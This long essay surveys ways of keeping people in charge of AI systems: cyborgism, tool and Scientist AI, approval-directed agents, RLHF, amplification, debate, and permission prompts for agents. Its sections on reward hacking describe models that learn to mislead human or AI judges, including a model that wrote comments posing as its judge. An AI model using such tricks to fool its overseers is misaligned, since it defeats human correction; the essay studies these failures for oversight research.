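The person can steer the model without writing much, because each passage they choose changes what the model writes next. As a rough illustration, suppose a text needs ten passages and each has a 70 per cent chance of staying on topic. Without a person choosing, all ten stay on topic about 3 per cent of the time (0.7^10). If the model instead writes five continuations at each point, the chance that at least one stays on topic is 99.8 per cent (1 − 0.3^5). A person who always recognises an on-topic passage would then complete the text about 98 per cent of the time, after reading 50 passages.

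Recognising a good passage is harder in some kinds of writing than in others. A novelist can treat an unexpected turn as part of the plot, but one false claim can ruin a scientific paper. The claim also becomes part of the model's context, so the model may go on to write more bad science. Alignment research is a difficult case because it often consists of arguments that nobody can test quickly.

The calculation would be the same if software chose the passages. Kees and janus warned that it would always be tempting to record people's choices and automate them. Yet their long-term plans, which they called extremely speculative, included training models on data from people's sessions to make the models more "in sync" with each user. A model that learned to predict which branch its user would choose could start choosing for them. It is hard to see how the plan could use such data without supplying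 one of the missing pieces.

Loom was also meant to teach its user how the model behaves. The evidence that it does so is mostly personal accounts, as Kees and janus acknowledge. The most detailed account is from janus, who began using GPT-3 in 2020 through the text game AI Dungeon and was soon spending hours a day on it.

### Whether the person is really steering

Kees and janus define a cyborg as a combination in which human preferences alone coordinate the thinking. Even sympathetic readers doubted that human preferences alone could do this, because the model does some of the steering. A Loom user chooses among continuations the model has written. If they all lean towards the same conclusion, the user can pick the best-written one and still end up at that conclusion. A base model can also write a character with goals, such as a salesman trying to close a deal, and the character's arguments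 may influence the user.

The essay replies that a base model only predicts the text, as if it already existed, and never makes a less accurate prediction in order to steer the text. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the model has a hidden plan, but it doesn't address a slant in the choices on offer, which can occur without a plan. It also doesn't cover the assistants most people use, because developers have trained them to do more than predict.

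A related objection is that nobody can say when a person working with a model still controls the combined system. In Baum and Laux's terms, a Loom user is a gate, because the text doesn't continue until they choose a branch. But the model's output can still steer the user's choices, even when every step requires one. The person and the model might also develop an aim that neither had at the start. Kees and janus accept that people could build such a system by accident, since their ideas about agency are partly intuitive, and they list a more formal account of agency as future work.

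One partial test of whether people are steering a model would be to give two people opposite aims and have them use it on the same question. If their results differ in the way their aims do, they are probably steering. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the evidence or the model might have persuaded them both. The test could detect that a person had some control, but it might miss a small, steady influence from the model.

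### Faster dangerous research and strain on the user

A tool that helps alignment researchers think may also help people trying to make AI more powerful. Kees and janus considered this the weakest part of their plan. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without training, keeping some of the software secret, and abandoning a line of work if it became too risky. They also hoped to find methods particularly suited to alignment research, which is wordier and more philosophical than most capabilities work.

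These precautions conflict with the plan's purpose. Kees and janus point out that the best barriers to a tool's spread are also likely to limit how much it helps. The precautions matter less now that companies sell capable AI agents to the public, because someone who wants to speed up AI development has little need for Loom.

The tools might also harm the people who use them. One early user of a similar setup described no longer feeling a boundary between their thoughts and the generated text, much as a player comes to feel that a game character is part of them. The user also warned about lost sleep and the model's tendency to continue any gloomy line of thought a person begins. In reply, janus reported having had the same experience of merging with the text and having designed interfaces to encourage it. But janus thought that seeing several continuations side by side offered some protection,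 because it showed that a hurtful remark was only one of many continuations the model might have produced. Even so, janus recommended the practice only to psychologically healthy and resilient people.

These accounts are too few to show how common the harm is, but they reveal a tension in the design. The model is meant to feel like part of the user's own mind, yet the user stays safe by remembering that it isn't. A user who has stopped noticing the boundary will also find it hard to tell which of them is setting the direction.

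### Tools, scientists and employees

Cyborgism asks for a person's choice every few sentences. Other researchers have proposed leaving goals to people with far less frequent contact.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted "tool AI" with agents. Both use the available data to calculate which action would score best on a given measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky compared the tool to Google Maps, which finds a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

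The weak point of an AI tool that suggests plans is how it displays them to the user. A plan to reform a country's tax system has more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool must choose which to mention, and to choose well it needs a good idea of what people care about. Unlike a driver, who can judge a suggested route by looking at it, a minister who follows a tax plan based on a two-page summary has left more of the decision to the system than the word "tool" suggests.

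In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions using those theories, weighting each by its probability. A scientist could ask how likely it is that a drug causes liver damage, but people would still decide whether to run a trial.

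Bengio and colleagues also suggested using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the chance exceeded a limit. People would then supply part of the goal by defining harm and setting the limit, and both choices need care. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each with just under a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, a limit of one in a thousand would allow them all, and about ten a day would cause harm.

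The reasoning in *Cyborgism* implies that a Scientist AI is an oracle, and that building a good one would supply several missing pieces of an agent. Bengio's team wants to avoid this by training the system to give honest probabilities rather than to achieve results. The disagreement is about whether a machine can work through a long and difficult question without pursuing even small goals along the way, such as finding the next useful fact. If it cannot, the Scientist AI plan has the same problem as the missile.

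Seth Herd, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal for hybrid learning systems, expects developers to build full agents whatever the risks. In 2024 he suggested giving these agents the central goal of following instructions from particular people. The machine would "do what I mean and check". An assistant told to raise sales of one product would ask before taking customers from the company's other products, and one told to open a European office would present possible plans before spending the budget. The machine would also have to keep accepting new instructions, including an order to stop.

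Checking the machine's interpretation matters most over a long series of instructions. If a machine interprets each instruction correctly 90 per cent of the time, it gets 20 in a row right only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If the machine repeats each task back to the person and this catches nine out of ten misunderstandings, the error rate per instruction falls to 1 per cent, and the chance of getting all 20 right rises to about 82 per cent. The benefit is smaller if the person approves the machine's version without reading it.

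| Design | What reaches the person | What the person returns | What the machine then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgism | Several continuations of a text | A chosen branch, sometimes with added words | Extends that branch |
| Tool AI | A recommended action with its likely results | Another request, if the advice is not good enough | Calculates again; the person carries out any action |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities of explanations and predictions | Questions, or a limit on acceptable risk | Answers, or blocks an agent's riskier actions |
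| Instruction-following AGI | A restated task, a plan or a question about what the person meant | An instruction or correction | Carries out the task and accepts new instructions |

Herd's machine has a goal of its own, but a person supplies its content. Human values don't have to be specified in advance, because the person can correct the machine as problems appear. The design depends on the machine becoming more capable slowly enough for those corrections to work. If training has produced a machine that only pretends to follow instructions, ordering it to tell the truth will not reveal the pretense.

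Herd acknowledges that the approach makes one problem worse, since whoever instructs a very capable AGI has enormous power. Even a well-meaning person may prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one. If they ask whether a safety method will still work on a much smarter system, they may have no quick way to tell if the answer is wrong.

### After the missing pieces arrived

Kees and janus were writing when language models could not reliably keep to a task by themselves. Kees kept working on the kind of tools they had proposed, and released Pantheon with Sofia Vanhanen in 2024. In Pantheon, a person types out a train of thought while AI characters add comments and questions, so the person still chooses the direction. Most developers instead gave models the ability to keep to a task, by training them to act and by building software around them.

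In December 2026, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory using Cogentic, a system of AI agents that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. One person worked with Cogentic on the proof, Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind.

新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes how the agents are organised. A coordinator splits the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents pursue them in parallel. Reviewers then assume that every step of a draft is wrong and every citation false until they have strict proof otherwise. A second group of reviewers compares the drafts to find shared blind spots. The system keeps a permanent record of verified intermediate results and dead ends so later rounds can build on them.

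In this arrangement, software does most of the jobs that *Cyborgism* gave to a person. The record provides continuity, and the reviewers do the pruning that a Loom user does by hand. The coordinator allocates effort and looks for gaps, but it must not guess the answer or favour a particular mathematical approach.

Cogentic's result weakens the case for keeping goals out of machines, because doing so now means giving up much more. A researcher who refused to use agents in 2023 gave up a rather poor assistant, but one who refuses today gives up a system that can complete a 191-page proof, and must compete with people who use one. The result is weaker evidence about the danger, because Cogentic's agents pursued a goal that people had given them, while the original argument concerns systems with goals of their own. Kees and janus expected agents good enough to transform research to arrive only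 shortly before dangerous ones, but they did not specify how shortly.

### What Carlo Pagano supplied

An ordinary whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in a number system that includes the square root of a negative number. Mathematicians measure the failure with a class group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a conjecture that predicts, among other things, how many elements of this group have the property that combining five copies of the element gives the neutral element. They expected the average over all such systems to be exactly 2, counting the neutral element itself and, on average, one other.

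Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but nobody had managed it for 5. The best bound, from 2000, let the average grow with roughly the fourth root of *X*, where *X* is the size up to which one counts the number systems. For *X* equal to a trillion, that allows an average of about 1,000, ignoring constants. According to 新智元, the work then went as follows:

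1. The agents reduced the bound to a power of the logarithm of *X*, which grows far more slowly.
2. They removed the logarithm and so proved that the average stays below some fixed number.
3. The research team urged the system on towards the exact value. The agents first showed that the average was greater than 1, and then that it was exactly 2.
4. Pagano studied the proof until its central idea was clear, and turned that idea into a method for any odd prime.
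5. Pagano gave the method back to the agents, which used it on other problems.

The agents' central idea was to replace the conjecture's one condition about fives with two that only involve doubling. Writing the group's rule as addition, they paired each element *x* with a second element *y* so that *y* = 2*x* and 2*y* = −*x*. Then 4*x* = −*x*, so 5*x* = 0, which is the condition in the conjecture. Similar chains exist for other primes. For example, doubling three times and returning to the start gives 8*x* = *x*, so 7*x* = 0.

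Using Pagano's general method, the agents found a new proof of the 1971 theorem. They also proved the results of a second, 70-page paper. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), one consequence is that the size of the class group is a multiple of three for a positive proportion of these number systems. Another DeepMind agent, Aletheia 2, obtained a new bound for the prime 7.

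According to Radar Digital, DeepMind says the system made both the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. 新智元 emphasizes the agents' independence more, saying they found the first proof before Pagano understood how it worked. The two accounts are compatible if Pagano guided what to attempt and the agents worked out how. Neither account says who chose the conjecture.

Pagano's clearest contribution therefore came after the first proof: understanding a long argument, seeing that it could apply more widely and choosing which problems to give the agents next. Even this work was partly shared, because Aletheia 2 helped digest Cogentic's output and extract the general method. Running the agents on the follow-up problems without that method would give a better idea of how much the human direction added.

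### Shorter instructions

In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Carl Franzen looked more broadly at that autumn's discoveries and wrote that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. Pagano's case fits the last of these well but not the claim about strategies, since the agents came up with the decisive approach to the prime 5.

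*Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) describes a similar division of work in a second mathematical project. The first author steered the agents with short instructions, and the agents wrote the detailed prompts for one another and the first complete argument. Independent reviewer agents checked each result before it was accepted into the project. The human authors later reviewed how the printed proof matched its computer-checked version and revised the text for readability.

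During the project, the working rules became a "skill", a set of instructions that agents can apply to other open problems. If some of those rules began as the first author's directions, later agents can follow them without being told again. A record of how a person directs agents can therefore reduce the need for that person, which is a modest version of what Kees and janus feared.

Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to supply a goal. In 1984, Cohen and Lenstra wrote one down precisely enough for a computer to check whether a proof achieves it. The research assistant reporting on the economic impact of generative AI has no goal that precise. Its user must decide whether wages matter more than productivity, and whose wages matter, and may change their mind after reading the first draft.

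## The person who judges the system's output

The research assistant's user may be unable to specify a good report in advance but still be able to tell which of two drafts is better. Many AI designs rely on this ability, using a person's judgments of the system's output in place of a written goal.

In some of these designs, the person judges output while the system is running. For example, the assistant writes three drafts, the user scores them, and the assistant submits the one with the highest score. In others, people judge thousands of examples beforehand, and developers use their answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts what score a person would give and then scores the output in their place. The first kind of system needs a person for every result, while the second relies on the reward model's predictions, including any mistakes it has learned.

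### An agent guided by approval

The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that chooses each action by estimating how highly a particular person would rate it. *Abstract approval-direction* defines the rating as the extent to which the person would consider the action good "upon reflection". A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. If its goal is to get a report as many readers as possible, it might buy fake ones. An approval-directed agent would do that only if it expected the person to consider it a good action upon reflection.

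One version works like this:

1. The agent lists the actions open to it.
2. It predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that the person would give each action after a few hours' thought.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.
4. The person can rate any action at any time, and the agent uses these ratings to improve its predictions.

The person therefore doesn't have to give permission for each action, but their continuing ratings keep the predictions accurate.

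The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent must either drive over a bridge or take a slightly longer road. It believes that the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that the person knows whether the bridge is sound. If the person always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the longer road only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the person instead gives the longer road 0.999, because it adds only a few minutes, the agent takes the longer road.

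Christiano expected this design to fail fairly gently. A bored person who rates actions carelessly would get a listless agent rather than a hostile one, and would probably notice. But the agent acts only on what looks good to both it and the person, so a brilliant plan that the person cannot appreciate gets a low rating. Christiano proposed improving the judge along with the agent, starting with simple versions of both.

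As with the Scientist AI, a sceptic can object that the agent might pursue intermediate goals, such as gathering information to predict the ratings better. Christiano replied that the same rule could govern the agent's internal steps, so that it would do a calculation because the person would approve of doing it. A program cannot check predicted approval every time it moves a number in memory, so the rule has to stop somewhere, but goal-directed programs have the same limit. A harder problem is that if the person misunderstands some actions and rates them too highly, a search for the highest rating will tend to find those actions.

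### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one consistently. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or say they cannot compare them, and the software discards any pair they cannot compare. With language models, people usually compare two answers to the same request.

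The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j*:

*P*(*i* preferred to *j*) = e^(*r*ᵢ) / (e^(*r*ᵢ) + e^(*r*ⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the chances the same. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, −log *P*, where *P* is the chance the model gave the answer that a person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that chance was 73 per cent and 1.31 if it was 27 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that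 often works well.

Once the reward model is ready, developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Data collection depended on the people who made the comparisons, but they do not score the new answers.

The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one answer is far better. The 2017 paper corrects for this by adding a fixed chance of error. For example, if raters choose at random one time in ten, they pick even an obviously better clip only 95 per cent of the time.

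A deeper assumption is that the person has a settled preference that the comparison reveals. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who compared AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. People failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. This is limited evidence against RLHF, because the swap came after the choice, which an ordinary system would have recorded correctly. It does suggest that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to check them.

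### What selection does to an imperfect judge

A judge can be right on average and still overrate the winner. Suppose the assistant writes 100 drafts and a judge scores each one. The score is the draft's true value plus the judge's error. If value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then

expected true value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)),

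where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. A high score can come from a good draft or from a lucky error, and the formula divides the credit according to how much each of them varies. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. With an error variance four times as large, only a fifth is.

The best of 100 normally distributed scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If true value has a variance of 1, the three judges below would pick these drafts:

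| Judge | Score of the winning draft | Its expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Error variance 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Error variance 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The least accurate judge reports the highest score and picks the worst winner, so a rising score is poor evidence of progress unless someone knows how accurate the judge is.

Errors of this kind reduce the gain from choosing among more drafts but don't reverse it. With an error variance of 1, choosing from 10,000 drafts instead of 100 would raise the expected true value from 1.8 to about 2.7. Averaging the scores of four judges whose independent errors each have variance 4 lowers the error variance to 1, which raises the share of the apparent gain that is real from a fifth to half.

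Wu ran a similar selection with real reward models, after swapping some of the human preferences used to train them. Each model chose the best of up to 64 answers to a request, and a model trained on the unaltered preferences then scored the chosen answer. When half of the preferences were swapped, they contained no information, and the model's choices were no better than random. Yet the model's own scores for its choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

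Developers could easily miss lesser damage. With 10 per cent of the preferences swapped, a standard accuracy test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The damage also depended on which preferences were swapped. Swapping the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest winners left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the 30 per cent that were closest, which are the ones a person is most likely to get wrong, nearly destroyed it.

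### Errors that the system can learn

The formula no longer applies if the system can deliberately cause the judge's errors. Suppose the assistant has ten hours to spend on a report. Each hour of checking facts adds one point to the report's value and one to its score. Each hour of polishing the prose adds nothing to the value but two points to the score, because the judge mistakes fluency for accuracy. Training that rewards the score will move all ten hours to polishing. The report will then score 20 and have no value, whereas ten hours of checking facts would have produced ten points of each. Averaging the scores of more judges would not help if they shared this weakness.

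Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a version of it that fools people as well as reward models. They trained models on two tasks, using either RLHF or an automatic reward designed to resemble human checking. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Then 35 people experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

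The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their work more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

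The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people much less often when their output was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The paper became a standard example of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined its code and found that the training was less ordinary than it had seemed. The software cut the stories off so early that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have found the answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained could do little except guess and sound confident.

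Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human judges. The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that the missing story text was realistic, because a person with little time cannot check a long text either.

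The reply has some merit, since people will often have to judge work they cannot check. But the experiment also withheld the truth from the model being judged, so it cannot show what a model that knew the truth would learn from a judge who didn't. Its numbers are best read as results from one unusual setup.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Both could read the whole problem. The reward rose but accuracy eventually fell, because the stronger model had found ways to fool the judge. For instance, it wrote comments as if it were the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did so in about 90 per cent of its answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn its judge's systematic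 errors, but it doesn't show which human errors a model would learn, because a person would not fall for that trick.

### One question through iterated amplification

Giving the judge more help may be better than trying to remove every weakness. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification, in which the help comes from the model being trained. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The result is better than the person or the model could produce alone, so it can serve as a training example. The process then repeats with harder questions.

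Suppose the research assistant has to find out whether generative AI has reduced translators' pay in the United States. The person has an hour and knows little about the subject.

1. **Split the question.** The person writes three smaller ones. How has translators' pay changed since 2022? How has pay changed in similar jobs that AI affects less? Did anything else happen to the translation business in those years?
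2. **Read the answers and follow up.** Three copies of the model reply. The second reports that translators' pay fell 6 per cent relative to similar jobs, but doesn't name the jobs, so the person asks which ones it used and why.
3. **Combine them.** The third copy has found that a fall in demand unrelated to AI explains about a third of the gap. The person writes, "Probably yes, by about 4 per cent."
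4. **Hand over the example.** The person's part is finished for now. Developers train the model to give that answer directly, along with the answers to many other questions that people have handled in the same way.
5. **Start again, one level up.** Now the person asks whether AI has reduced pay across the whole economy. They can ask about translators in a single question, because the new model no longer needs it broken down.

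The person never reads more than a few short answers, but the work behind each answer grows quickly. If every question splits into three, an answer represents four human-sized pieces of work after the first round, 13 after the second, 40 after the third and 364 after the fifth.

Mistakes can grow in the same way. If each of 364 pieces has a 1 per cent chance of error, and any error ruins the result, the final answer is right less than 3 per cent of the time (0.99^364). The real figure should be higher, since a person can notice when two answers conflict and ask again. Still, the method needs a way to catch errors before training builds them into the next model.

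Splitting also works better for some questions than for others. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic problems, which have well-defined parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that parts of a research question may be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is secretly scheming. If the person misjudges that, every conclusion that depends on the experiment may be wrong.

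The same paper replies that each part only has to be easier to judge than the whole. A person who would be right 60 per cent of the time about the whole question may do better on its parts, even if they are never certain about any of them. It is not known how often this holds for the research that matters most to AI safety. In the translator example, choosing which jobs to compare is probably the hardest step, and splitting the question has not made it easier.

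### Training helpers for the judge

In amplification, the person and the model build an answer together. Recursive reward modelling uses AI helpers to judge an answer that another model has already written. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this method as a way to get agents to follow their users' intentions.

Developers might train one helper model to check whether an article supports a claim, and another to look for statistical mistakes. A person can train each helper by comparing its outputs, because checking one article or one calculation is manageable. The person then uses the helpers' notes to compare two long reports, and these comparisons train a reward model for the model that writes the reports. Later, the report-writing model can help judge something larger, such as a policy based on fifty reports.

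Faults at each level carry over to the level above. If the first helper has learned to write reassuring notes about weak evidence, the person comparing reports will reward bad reports, and the person judging the policy will be even further from the original article. The defence is that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and that people can still inspect samples at the lowest level, where the tasks are small.

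That defence is plausible when the person is judging a citation, but less plausible when they are judging a policy whose effects take ten years to appear. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank this method against debate or against rewarding a model's intermediate steps, at least for agents in everyday use.

### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The person doesn't have to find the flaw in a report, because the opposing system can win by pointing it out. Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. For example, one system might argue that AI cut translators' pay, and the other that the main study used the wrong comparison group. The first defends the choice of group, the second quotes a footnote, and after a few turns the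 person only has to read the footnote.

A long argument can undermine a debate between AI systems. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a case in 1,000 steps, one of them false. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step, so the judge sees a detailed case met by a vague denial. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a different set of rules, called prover–estimator debate. One system breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it no longer has to identify the false step with certainty.

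According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), mathematical guarantees for debate usually assume that an efficient algorithm does the checking and that only a few human judgments are needed. When a person does the checking, the guarantee must also account for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Someone has to measure both rates for each use.

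Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method. One copy of their model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge read both. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it had without the critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the final answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which may be the more useful result because nobody can tell when to stop training in a subject without known answers.

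In early trials of the debate, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for good criticism. The researchers had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

### Whether the help works for people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test with people. Across the study, 507 people judged claims about scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief about the subject. In the main debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per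 cent. In a comparison group, one AI adviser argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The nine-point difference between the groups' final results is a fairer measure. Combining people's separate votes worked better, especially when confident judges' votes counted for more, and reached 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing.

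Accuracy of 58 per cent is a real improvement for someone judging an unfamiliar subject, but developers who used those verdicts as training labels would get a poor signal, because about 42 per cent would be wrong. In Wu's experiment, random errors in one-sixth to one-third of the labels were enough to halve the reward signal. Keeping only confident verdicts would help. In a larger set of Carro and colleagues' data, verdicts given with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

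People judging a debate can also reward the wrong things. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changes in presentation unrelated to the truth moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Debate's advantage over a single adviser in the other study was about as large, although the two experiments used different subjects and cannot be compared exactly.

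True answers do seem somewhat easier to argue for than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser talked with people who were not told whether they had answered correctly. It persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48 per cent when arguing for a false one. A judge who often relies on such advice without feedback will still accept many false answers.

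AI helpers that show evidence look more promising than those that give verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, better than the people, but it did worse than them on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers gave people those sentences and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest. Overall accuracy was 89.3 per cent when people judged their sentences without help and 91.3 per cent when they also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. If people judged the same 280 sentences both times, their accuracy on those sentences rose from about 71 to about 85 per cent.

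People relied too much on the AI when it showed its verdict and confidence along with the evidence. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so an AI assistant that helps a new rater may be useless to an experienced one.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two other kinds of help on eight sets of safety-related tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. One showed people three possible answers with reasons. The other divided the task into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people did worse on the items that the AI got wrong. Panels of three people were right on about 36 per cent of these items without help, and on only 21 or 22 per cent with it.

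Human judges are most needed for those items. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with the first kind of help and to 84.9 per cent with the second. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one. The comparison was observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop, but the effect is large and consistent enough to be hard to dismiss.

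These experiments suggest that the right kind of help lets people judge somewhat better than they could alone, on questions whose answers researchers already know. None of them shows people reliably judging work far beyond their understanding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, though every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

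### AI judges in place of people

By 2026, developers often used AI judges as well as human ones in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model compares or scores answers, usually under written instructions. It can judge far more answers than people can, at lower cost. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind say the method could become dominant for tasks without known answers, which suggests it was not yet dominant. They think it would be natural for each generation of models to judge the next.

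Some training needs neither a human nor an AI judge. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a simple program can compare the model's answer with it, and other programs can test computer code. Human and AI judges are left with work that is harder to check, such as long summaries, open-ended research and choices between competing values.

Even when an AI judges the output, it doesn't fully replace people. Shi and colleagues write that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", including in methods where an AI applies principles that people have chosen. People may score fewer outputs themselves, but they write the AI judge's instructions and supply the answers developers use to test it. An error in those answers can affect every score the judge gives.

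AI judges also have weaknesses. Wu gave fifteen models a version of the swapped-preference test. Nine almost always detected when the experimenter attributed the wrong choice to them. But when the experimenter correctly stated their choice and then pressed them to change it, the typical model changed it 91 per cent of the time. When Wu removed one model's written reasons for its choice from the conversation, the rate at which it accepted a false attribution rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

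Help designed for people doesn't always work for AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments without planted beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but made stronger judges slightly worse.

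Replacing people with AI judges also reduces variety among the judges. Shi and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of people and an AI model than between those of two AI models. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either judge gave it, a person and a model together would have been right on 78 to 79 per cent of the test items, compared with 75 per cent for the two models. A developer who replaces the last human judge with a second model may therefore lose corrections that neither model would have made.

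## The person who must approve each action, and the limit on speed

The research assistant's user can throw away a bad report, but an agent that works directly on a computer can delete files or publish a password before anyone has judged its work. Many such agents therefore have to ask permission first. Waiting for a person's approval matters little while the agent is slow, but as the agent gets faster, the wait can come to take up most of the time a job takes.

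### A request to delete some branches

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's log of incidents, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, and it may exist on the user's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or on both. If the user has to approve each command, the exchange goes roughly like this:

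1. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and composes a command to delete them.
2. It stops before running the command, shows it to the user and asks for permission.
3. The user allows it once, allows all commands of that kind from then on, or refuses.
4. If the user agrees, the command runs and the agent continues with the result. If the user refuses, the branches stay, and the agent has to find another way or ask what the user meant.

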